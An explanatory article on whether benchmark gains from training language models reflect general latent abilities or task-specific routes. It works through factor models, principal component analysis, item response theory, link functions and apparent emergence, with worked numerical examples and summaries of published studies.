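# Do training gains on AI benchmarks come from general abilities or task-specific routes?

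## What would it mean for training to raise scores through a general ability?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. Benchmark tasks include solving competition mathematics problems, answering science questions and fixing bugs in real software. Suppose a laboratory changes how it trains a model, and the model then scores higher on four benchmarks. It may have improved at an ability that all four require, such as keeping a long argument consistent. Or it may have learned four separate tasks, in which case it would do no better on a fifth.

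Researchers often skip this question. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that they mostly report benchmark results as if these were the capabilities themselves, treating a good score on a mathematics benchmark as an ability to reason mathematically. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is only evidence for an ability, and that inferring the ability from it requires an explicit theory of what the ability is. Without that theory, it is unclear which abilities have improved when a score rises.

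### What developers change when they change training

Two stages of training matter most for this question, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, describes both. In pretraining, developers train a model on enormous amounts of varied data; a language model learns to predict the next word. This produces a base model, which developers refine in post-training. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a dataset chosen for some purpose, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises outputs they do not. Both stages use compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips. Researchers often measure it by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

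A training intervention is any deliberate change to this process, such as more pretraining compute, different data, or an extra post-training step. The kind of intervention does not establish whether it raises scores through a general ability or a task-specific route. Extra compute spent on the same mixed text is not aimed at any particular benchmark, but that text may include a good deal of exam material. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems might strengthen the checking of intermediate steps, which would help with other work too.

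### An ability that nobody observes

No instrument measures a model's reasoning ability directly, as a tape measure does height. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, which they can define but only estimate from its signs. A latent ability is a construct that researchers assume influences scores on several benchmarks. They look for signs of it in a battery, a set of benchmarks that they give to the same models.

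The simplest mathematical form of the idea is the latent factor model:

score on a benchmark = loading × latent ability + remainder

*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) sets out this model for psychological questionnaires. Every score is standardised, so that the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of spread. The loading is how much a benchmark's score changes when the latent ability rises by one unit. The remainder is everything else that affects the score, including chance and skills that only this benchmark requires.

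*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies the same method to language models, treating tasks as test questions and models as test takers. It presents the analogy as mathematical rather than cognitive. A latent ability in this sense has to account for how scores rise and fall together across models, but it need not resemble anything in a human mind.

### The causal diagram

A diagram of the possible routes from training to scores has the training intervention on the left, the latent ability in the middle, and the benchmarks on the right. One arrow runs from the intervention to the ability. An arrow also runs from the ability to each benchmark, and its strength is the benchmark's loading. Other arrows may run directly from the intervention to individual benchmarks.

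The ability in the middle column is a mediator, a variable that the intervention changes and that in turn changes the scores. The part of a score gain that passes through the mediator is the indirect effect. The part that follows a straight arrow from the intervention to the scores is the direct effect, or task-specific route. It includes anything that bypasses the mediator, such as practice on the same type of task, familiarity with an answer format, or memorised answers. "Direct" is slightly misleading, since the mechanism can be slow and complicated.

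VanderWeele and Vansteelandt draw two versions of this diagram for a treatment in a randomised trial. In one, the treatment changes the latent variable, which in turn changes the questionnaire items; in the other, the treatment changes each item separately. Because the same factor model is consistent with both, they distinguish a basic factor model, which describes how the items vary together, from a structural one, which adds the causal claim that anything that affects the items does so only through the latent variable. Researchers tend to establish the basic model and then assume the structural one.

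It is easy to make the same mistake with language models. A single factor that summarises the scores of several hundred existing models describes how those particular models differ. A new training recipe may change scores in a way that explains little of the difference among the earlier models.

Psychologists have asked the same question about schooling. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) diagram three ways that years of education might affect scores on ten cognitive tests: only through general intelligence, through general intelligence and also directly on some tests, or only directly.

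Some hypotheses about language models assume from the start that training raises scores through general abilities. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) proposes that performance depends on a small number of capabilities, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they convert training compute into those capabilities. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats fine-tuning as an intervention on latent capabilities, which govern benchmark scores and may influence one another. Taken strictly, both proposals rule out gains that bypass the capabilities. How well they work as approximations may depend on the intervention.

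### Two recipes and four benchmarks

Suppose four standardised benchmarks, A, B, C and D, have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on one latent ability. A general training recipe raises that ability by 0.5 and has no other effect. A mixed recipe also raises it by 0.5, but directly raises the score on D by a further 0.40, perhaps because its training data contain many exercises in D's style.

| Benchmark | Loading | Gain from the general recipe | Gain from the mixed recipe |
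|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Each gain follows from one rule:

gain = loading × rise in ability + direct effect

For D under the mixed recipe, this gives a gain of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.40 = 0.70, of which 0.30 is indirect and 0.40 is direct. Under the general recipe, the direct effects are all zero, so the gains are proportional to the loadings. Under the mixed recipe they are not, because D has the largest gain despite having the smallest loading on the ability.

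The example stipulates that the ability rises by 0.5, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate that change from the same scores the ability is supposed to explain. A drill recipe that left the ability unchanged but had four direct effects of 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 would reproduce the general recipe's results exactly. This would be an odd coincidence, but an evaluator could not rule it out from those four results alone. The two recipes would give different results on tasks outside the battery.

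### What depends on the route

Suppose there is a fifth benchmark, E, with a loading of 0.8, that the developers have not worked on and that their training data does not include. The general and mixed recipes should each raise E's score by 0.40, and the drill recipe should not change it. An evaluator who saw only D's gain of 0.70 under the mixed recipe, and attributed all of it to ability, would infer that ability rose by 0.70 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.17, and would expect E to gain 0.93, more than twice the true figure.

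Kearns argues that people who use the models have little interest in a particular mathematics benchmark. They want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or teach children. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) makes a similar complaint about programming. Developers who fine-tune for a task and then test on that same task may see a "capability jump" that is largely specialisation. Even a real rise in ability helps some tasks very little. A task with a loading of 0.1 would gain only 0.05 from the general recipe.

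The route also affects how well an average score reflects ability. The four gains average 0.375 under the general recipe and 0.475 under the mixed one. Dividing by the mean loading, 0.75, gives the correct rise in ability, 0.5, for the general recipe but about 0.63 for the mixed one, which overstates the mixed recipe's effect on ability by about a quarter. Jo and Wilson trace the habit of averaging to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century approach that treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. They note that averaging in practice amounts to assuming that all questions are equally informative about ability.

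The average can still be useful. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt allow that a scale can remain a reasonable summary of its items after the structural interpretation has failed, if people read it as an average of those items. Here, 0.475 is the correct average rise in the four scores, but it is a poor measure of how much more able the model became, and seeing why requires looking at the benchmarks one by one.

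After the mixed recipe, a model of average ability scores 0.40 on D, the targeted benchmark. A model without that training would need an ability of about 0.67 to match it. Equal scores on D therefore no longer indicate equal ability when only one of the models had the training. If every laboratory adopted the recipe and got the same direct effect, D would still rank new models as before, and only comparisons with older models would be misleading. Uneven adoption would also distort comparisons among new models.

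VanderWeele and Vansteelandt consider a related case, in which a treatment directly affects two items of a questionnaire and becomes common. Suppose a popular training recipe directly affected both C and D. Scores on the two would then move together partly because some models had the recipe and others lacked it. A factor analysis of the newer models could return different loadings, or a second factor, even though the benchmark questions had not changed. This cannot happen in a structural model, because every influence on the items passes through the latent variable.

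Training can target a benchmark without cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish contamination, where a benchmark's own test data enter the training data, from what they call training on the test task, where developers use knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training. They do not consider the latter malpractice. One example is task exposure, which means training on material that resembles a benchmark's task but contains none of its test questions. Task exposure may teach a useful skill while still making the score a worse guide to broader abilities.

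### Between general and task-specific

Whether a gain counts as a direct effect depends on which abilities the analyst includes in the diagram, which so far has had only one. Suppose A tests law, B tests biology, C and D both test programming, and a training recipe improves only programming. With a single general ability in the diagram, the gains on C and D appear as two direct effects. If the analyst adds a programming ability with arrows only to C and D, the same gains become indirect effects through that ability, even though the model and its scores haven't changed.

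The choice of ability matters because it changes which other scores one should expect to rise. A gain in programming ability should carry over to an untried programming benchmark and have little effect on history questions. Kearns gives two conditions, borrowed from measurement theory, for taking such an ability seriously. Benchmarks meant to measure it should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they correlate with benchmarks of something else. If mathematics scores tracked trivia scores as closely as they tracked other mathematics scores, there would be little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

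*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single benchmark may mix several types of task and that the same type may appear in several benchmarks. Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, which are built for this situation and specify the skills each question requires. Their example is 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. Training that improved subtraction would help with every question that requires it, in any benchmark.

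Gains specific to one benchmark also vary in how broadly they apply. D's direct effect of 0.40 might reflect a skill that works on any new question of D's type, or it might depend on D's answer format and vanish when the format changes. If the training data were contaminated with D's questions, the gain might be limited to questions the model has already seen. All three count as task-specific within the four-benchmark battery, but a user whose daily work resembles D would benefit from the first and get nothing from the last.

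A deeper objection is that the diagram's middle column assumes an ability is a common cause of the scores below it. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, a review of research on schooling, also describes an alternative called mutualism, in which narrow abilities correlate because they influence one another and the general factor only summarises the result. On that account, an intervention can act only on narrow abilities, and any wider improvement spreads from them. If the same were true of language models, training one skill could produce broad gains without a general ability. Gains on untested tasks would then depend on how strongly the trained skill influences other skills, and a loading on the general factor might be a poor guide to that.

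## How are latent abilities estimated from benchmark scores?

In the example of benchmarks A to D, the loadings were given. For real models, researchers have to estimate both the loadings and each model's ability from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They infer these from how the columns vary together. If models that score high on A also tend to score high on B, then something that separates strong models from weak ones on A also does so on B.

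Researchers mostly use principal component analysis, common factor analysis or item response theory to estimate abilities from a table of benchmark scores. These methods can give different loadings for the same table, and the loadings determine how much a gain in general ability should raise each score.

### Principal component analysis

A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Analysts usually standardise the scores on each benchmark first, since otherwise the benchmarks with the widest spread would dominate. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The second component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until no variance remains. The analysis gives the weights for each component,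 each model's score on it, and the share of the total variance it explains.

If benchmarks share only one ability, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. A and B therefore correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and C and D at 0.42. The first component of these correlations has weights of 0.54, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.44 and explains 67% of the variance. Because the weights are similar, a model's score on the component is close to its unweighted average across the benchmarks.

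In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied this method to 77 base models from 21 families. Each family was a set of models of different sizes from one developer's recipe. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability, and less than 1% of the scores were missing. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted it as general capability. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three components explained about 97% of the variance. The researchers left post-trained models out of this analysis to keep it simple, but a separate analysis that included GPT-4 and Claude 2 gave similar results.

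*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports an even larger first component. Its table has 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the cells contain a score, so the main analysis uses the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks. The first component explains 90% of the variance in those results. Krakauer also split the models by release date, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to release models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. He suggests that the general factor is splintering, but four are very few models to base this on. They can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random, and Krakauer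 acknowledges that he cannot confirm a second factor statistically.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the underlying data. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on every benchmark. To check whether the other components were more than noise, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline, and the rest were consistent with noise.

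The second component had positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI attributes this pattern to Anthropic's priorities. If that is right, one developer's training choices can produce a separate component, so components don't necessarily reflect natural divisions of ability.

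Principal component analysis has no error term. Kearns compares its equation with the factor model's and shows that the components account for all the variance in the benchmark scores, while the factor model treats some of it as error. The components therefore include variance from lucky guesses, wrongly marked answers and skills that only one benchmark requires.

### Common factor analysis

Common factor analysis estimates the loadings in the latent factor model directly. With standardised scores and one factor, the square of a benchmark's loading is the share of its variance that the ability explains. For benchmark A, this share is 81%. The other 19% comes from the remainder and is unique to A. The method excludes unique variance and finds the loadings whose products best reproduce the correlations between benchmarks.

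Factor analysis would recover the correct loadings for A to D, and the factor would explain (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49 + 0.36) ÷ 4, or 57.5%, of the variance. Principal component analysis put the figure at 67% because the component absorbed some of the unique variance. D's correlation with the first component is 0.73, although its loading on the ability is only 0.60, while A's correlation is close to its loading. An evaluator who treated these correlations as loadings would expect D to gain 81% as much as A from a general training recipe, when the correct figure is 67%.

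The method's main assumption is that the remainders of different benchmarks are uncorrelated. Two benchmarks with the same unusual answer format would violate it, since some models would do better on both for reasons unrelated to the ability. The analyst also has to decide how many factors to extract. With more than one, the loadings are not unique, because the analyst can rotate the factors without changing how well they fit. Rotating them redefines each factor as a mixture of the old ones. Most analysts choose a rotation that gives each benchmark a large loading on one factor and small loadings on the rest. This makes the factors easier to name, but it spreads the shared variance among them.

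In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) took this approach with 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of language model tests. They used a standard procedure for balancing fit against simplicity to settle on three factors, and chose a rotation that allowed the factors to correlate. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Based on the tasks with the highest loadings, they interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (basic text prediction).

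The factor names are partly guesswork. A test of social bias and a test of truthfulness had some of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, while two tests of deductive reasoning had weak ones. The model also fit poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index for which Kearns gives 0.90 as the conventional minimum. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and found three groups of tasks similar to the original ones. The factors are also correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, so a further general factor could underlie them.

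That study was exploratory: the data determined which tasks went with which factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher specifies this beforehand and tests whether the correlations fit. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with a confirmatory model based on a theory of human intelligence, with four abilities under one general factor. They fitted it to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The confirmatory model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Models with one or two factors fitted poorly.

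Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit with a bifactor model, in which every test depends on a general factor and some also depend on a narrower one, here combining knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81. This is good evidence that a general factor can summarise the scores, but weaker evidence for this structure, because they chose it after other models had failed on the same data and made it fit by adding three correlations between the parts of test scores that the factors left unexplained. An earlier analysis by Ilić, which Ruan and colleagues cite, attributed 85% of performance on the leaderboard and on GLUE, an older set of language tests, to a single factor.

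### Item response theory

The methods above usually start from total scores and assume that a benchmark's score rises in a straight line with ability. Item response theory, or IRT, can start from the answers to individual questions, which researchers call items. It gives the probability that a particular model will answer a particular question correctly. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a common version with two properties for each question:

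probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.702 × discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination is how sharply that chance rises around that point. Suppose a model's ability rises from 0 to 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0. With a discrimination of 1, the chance of a correct answer rises from 50% to about 85%, but with a discrimination of 0.5 it rises to only about 70%. Discrimination is therefore similar to a loading, except that the same rise in ability adds less to the score when the question is very easy or far too hard for the model.

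The analyst has to estimate abilities and question properties at the same time. Takayama and Shimizu begin with rough starting values, hold the question properties fixed while they improve the ability estimates, then do the reverse, and repeat until the values settle. The answers don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and so would doubling both while halving the discriminations. The analyst must therefore choose a zero point and a unit, and an ability of 1.5 has meaning only relative to that choice.

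This version of IRT assumes that one ability accounts for all the correlation between questions, and that a question has the same difficulty and discrimination for every group of models. It also needs results from many distinct models, but researchers may have only a few dozen, even for a benchmark with thousands of questions. Testing the same model again does not add to that number. Takayama and Shimizu combined results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and found systematic differences in estimated ability between the two evaluation procedures. An evaluator comparing models before and after training would need to use the same procedure both times.

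IRT can also treat a whole benchmark as a single question with its own difficulty and slope, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. This approach requires far less data, but it hides differences between the questions within a benchmark.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the abilities behind six benchmarks, using the individual answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Fitting all the questions at once was impractical, so they fitted repeated samples instead. They prefer a bifactor structure, in which each question depends on a general ability and on one ability specific to its benchmark. Its misfit score was 0.05 (lower is better), compared with 0.06 for a structure with a single general ability and 0.09 for one with six unrelated abilities.

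However, the six unrelated abilities did just as well as the bifactor structure at separating right from wrong answers that the researchers had held back. Both scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the single general ability scored 0.90. The evidence for a general factor therefore comes from the correlations between benchmarks, which the unrelated abilities cannot explain, and hardly at all from predicting individual answers.

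Under all six structures, some pairs of questions remained correlated after Hardy and colleagues had accounted for the abilities. The more flexible structures also still fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. The ability "specific" to a mathematics benchmark may therefore include quirks of the evaluation that have little to do with mathematics. The researchers also ranked the models by estimated general ability, after controlling for influences such as who had submitted them. Only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%, although about 90% of those models remained in the top 10%.

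### Why the shares differ

In the following table, the share of variance that the leading component or factor explains runs from a third to nine-tenths.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | First component nearly 80%; first three about 97% |
| Krakauer | 19 of 39 | 5 of 14 | Principal components | First component 90% |
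| Jin and colleagues | 4,576 | 6 | Principal components | First three components 76%, 15% and 6% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | Principal components | First component about 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | General factor 66% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three rotated factors | 33%, 31% and 17% |

Some of this variation comes from the method alone. If the average correlation among p benchmarks is r, the first principal component must explain at least (1 + (p − 1) × r) ÷ p of the variance. The 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study have an average correlation of 0.73, so their first component would explain at least 75%, compared with 66% for the general factor in the bifactor model. The difference is larger for Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks, where an average correlation of 0.56 implies a first component of at least 58%,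 compared with the figure of 33%. That figure is lower because of the rotation, so it isn't evidence that the general factor is less than half as strong as the one Ruan and colleagues found.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU, and three of those nine, covering law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. Test length matters too, because random error lowers correlations and largely cancels out over thousands of questions. The average correlation among their six shortest tests was 0.63. The data behind Epoch's index are much more varied and include tests of vision, games and computer-aided design, which probably helps explain why the first component is smaller there.

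A table that includes both very weak and very strong models will tend to show a large general factor, whatever the benchmarks. Krakauer argues that early models do badly on everything and late ones do well on everything, so pooling models from different release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks. Many entries on public leaderboards are also light modifications of the same few base models, so thousands of rows may contain far fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 entries to 591 for this reason, although they got similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415.

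Finally, researchers handle missing scores in different ways. Krakauer left out models with incomplete results, which could bias the sample towards models that developers chose to test widely. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar cases. This keeps more models in the analysis, but some of the correlations depend on the rule for filling gaps. It is hard to say whether that rule makes the first component larger or smaller.

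### Different base models, different components

The components can depend on which models are included, even when the benchmarks and method stay the same. Jin and colleagues showed this with the Open LLM Leaderboard. They grouped fine-tuned models by base model, using the eight most common base models, and ran a separate principal component analysis on each group. They then compared the spaces defined by each group's first three components, using a distance measure that is 0 when two spaces coincide.

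The spaces for five base models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) nearly coincided, with distances of at most 0.03. The spaces for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were between 0.23 and 0.36 from those five, though Gemma and Mistral were only 0.05 from each other. Qwen2.5-0.5B may differ because such a small model scores close to chance on hard benchmarks, which would leave little real variation to analyse. That would not explain Gemma or Mistral, which are similar in size to several of the five.

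Jin and colleagues hid some benchmark scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B and tried to reconstruct them. Their errors were smaller when they used only that base model's descendants than when they used the whole leaderboard. The additional data made the predictions worse because much of it came from models whose scores were correlated differently.

A benchmark's loadings therefore depend on the population of models used to estimate them. An evaluator might estimate loadings from descendants of Llama and use them to judge a new way of fine-tuning Mistral. If the gains differed from what the loadings predicted, the evaluator might call the difference task-specific when the loadings were wrong for Mistral. Kearns doubts that language models form a stable population. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the available models change much faster than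 human abilities do.

### A strong first factor without a shared cause

If one factor explained 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, that would not prove that a single ability produced them, even with a complete table, a well-chosen set of models and no measurement error. Likewise, a basic factor model does not establish a structural one. Krakauer describes several theories of human intelligence that accept the general factor as a statistical regularity but deny that a single capacity causes it. Two of them are easy to apply to language models.

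Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling model assumes that people have many small, independent mental skills and that each test draws on a sample of them. Tests correlate because their samples overlap. For example, models might have 100 independent skills that vary equally among them, and eight benchmarks might each require a random 80 of those skills and score their sum. Two benchmarks would then share about 64 skills, so their correlation would be about 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8. The first principal component would explain more than 80% of the variance, much as it did for Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks, even though there is no general ability in this example.

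In such a world, training that improved one skill would raise the raw score on every benchmark that required it and not change the others, regardless of the benchmarks' loadings. Training that improved all 100 skills together would be hard to distinguish from a rise in general ability. A language model might plausibly improve this way, since varied text could teach many small skills at once.

In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities help each other grow. A simplified version has two abilities, mathematics and programming. Each ability's final level is its own starting level plus half the other's final level. If the starting levels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the final levels correlate at 0.8. A factor analyst would find a strong general factor on which both abilities load equally, and would expect an intervention that raised this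 factor to improve both equally. But training that raised the starting level of mathematics by 1 would raise the final level of mathematics by 1.33 and that of programming by 0.67.

Language models' scores also correlate because their training data overlap, developers work to improve results on well-known benchmarks, and larger models tend to do better on most tasks. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in these analyses is often little more than a stand-in for model size.

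Epoch AI illustrates the same problem with two hypothetical worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that require separate work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It suggests that a better test would be to find an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders would struggle to know what is unusual for a model, because they cannot see its training data.

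## How does the link between ability and score distort the size of a gain?

In the example of benchmarks A to D, a given rise in ability always added the same amount to a score. Accuracy can't keep rising at the same rate, because it can't go above 100%. A model that scores 95% can gain at most five points, however much its ability improves. Researchers call the curve that turns ability into expected score the link function. It is usually S-shaped, so a gain in accuracy depends on where the model started as well as on how much its ability rose.

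### From one parameter to four

Item response theory offers a family of these curves. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the most general of the common versions, which has four parameters for each question:

probability of a correct answer = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

The simpler versions fix some of these parameters in advance:

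| Version | What can differ from question to question | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter | Difficulty | One discrimination for all questions; floor 0%, ceiling 100% |
| Two parameters | Difficulty, discrimination | Floor 0%, ceiling 100% |
| Three parameters | Difficulty, discrimination, floor | Ceiling 100% |
| Four parameters | Difficulty, discrimination, floor, ceiling | Nothing |

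The formula from Takayama and Shimizu is the two-parameter version. The examples below leave out its constant of 1.702, which only changes the unit of discrimination.

The floor is the score that a very weak model approaches. On a question with four options, guessing gives 25%, but Land and Bikel point out that the floor can be lower if models are especially likely to pick one of the wrong options. The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the answer marked as correct. It may be low because the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the question is too hard for even the best models tested.

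Land and Bikel fitted the four-parameter curve to 19,164 questions from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. About two-thirds of the questions had a ceiling above 99.9%, but 151 had a ceiling of almost zero. To find mistakes in the answer keys, they compared how well ceilings of 0% and 100% explained the models' answers to each question. Among the 200 most suspect questions, 95% of those that weren't subjective were mislabelled, although this check relied on the judgment of other language models.

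### Where the curve is steepest

In the two-parameter version, let P be the probability of a correct answer, a the discrimination, and x = a × (ability − difficulty). Then P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), and its slope with respect to x is e^(−x) ÷ (1 + e^(−x))². Since 1 − P = e^(−x) ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), that slope is simply P × (1 − P). Each unit of ability adds a units to x, so:

rise in P per unit of ability = a × P × (1 − P)

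This is largest when P is 50%, where it equals a ÷ 4. At 5% or 95% it is only about a fifth as large. For a question with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the same one-unit rise in ability has very different effects:

| Ability before and after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24 |
| 3 to 4 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 3 |

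An evaluator can undo the distortion by converting accuracy into log-odds, the natural logarithm of *P* ÷ (1 − *P*). In the two-parameter version, the log-odds equal *x*, so a one-unit rise in ability raises them by *a*, whatever the model's starting ability. In all three rows of the table, the log-odds rise by exactly 1.

Converting scores to log-odds also magnifies noise at the extremes. On a test of 100 questions, one extra correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.04 if the model started at 50%, but by 0.70 if it started at 98%. A lucky guess near the top could therefore look like a substantial rise in ability.

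A floor of 25% moves the curve's steepest point to a score of 62.5%, halfway between the floor and the 100% ceiling, and reduces the maximum slope by a quarter.

Most benchmarks also mix easy and hard questions, which flattens the curve for the benchmark as a whole. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of 2. A rise in ability from −0.5 to 0.5 then raises average accuracy from about 45% to 55%, less than half the gain it would produce if every question had a difficulty of 0. Two benchmarks with similar starting accuracy and equally discriminating questions can therefore show different gains from the same improvement in ability.

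### Tasks with many steps

The distortion is greater when a task has several steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. Suppose a task has ten steps and mistakes are independent. Raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% raises accuracy on the whole task from 35% to 60%. An increase from 50% to 60% on each step is twice as large in percentage points, but it raises accuracy on the whole task only from 0.1% to 0.6%.

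Equal gains in ability can also look like a sudden breakthrough. If each step has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0, abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give scores of about 0.1%, 4%, 28% and 62% on ten-step tasks. The weakest model would probably complete none of 100 such tasks, and an evaluator might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

### Apparent emergence

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described some abilities of language models as emergent, meaning that they are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model produces text one piece, or token, at a time. If a correct answer requires several tokens,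 its probability is roughly the probability of getting one token right, raised to the power of the number of tokens. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which they acknowledge is not true, but the resulting curves resemble the published jumps.

They tested this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they re-marked the same answers by how many tokens needed changing to correct them, scores improved smoothly with model size. Adding more test questions showed that even the smallest model was above chance under all-or-nothing marking.

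The same pattern appears in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tasks. More than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence there used one of two metrics, which give credit either for matching the target text exactly or for giving the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and his co-authors conclude that some of the claimed cases are products of the analysis, but they do not rule out emergence.

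Ruan and colleagues found smooth curves by looking at more models. They point out that if researchers test only five models across a huge range of sizes, a smooth but steep curve can look like a break. They took four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. For each task, they used only weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating accuracy to estimated model capability, and the curves accurately predicted the scores of stronger models. The published curves also held for models released later, including one with 405 billion parameters. Training compute alone was a much worse predictor, probably because developers get different amounts of capability from the same compute.

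### Fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

If a task's score stays at chance until a model reaches some level of capability, a training intervention might change that level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested this with the open OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used copies saved at many points during pretraining to get closely spaced levels of capability. The four benchmarks covered exam questions (MMLU), mathematical word problems (GSM8K), common sense and grammar.

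They measured each copy's strength by its pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. They then compared its accuracy in two conditions. In one, the model saw only a few worked examples in its prompt. In the other, they had fine-tuned it on the task. They described each set of results with a flat line that bends upwards:

accuracy = floor + slope × (threshold − loss), or just the floor if the loss is above the threshold

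Fine-tuning consistently shifted the threshold, or point of emergence, towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data shifted it further. At the same pretraining loss, the shift was about the same for all three model sizes.

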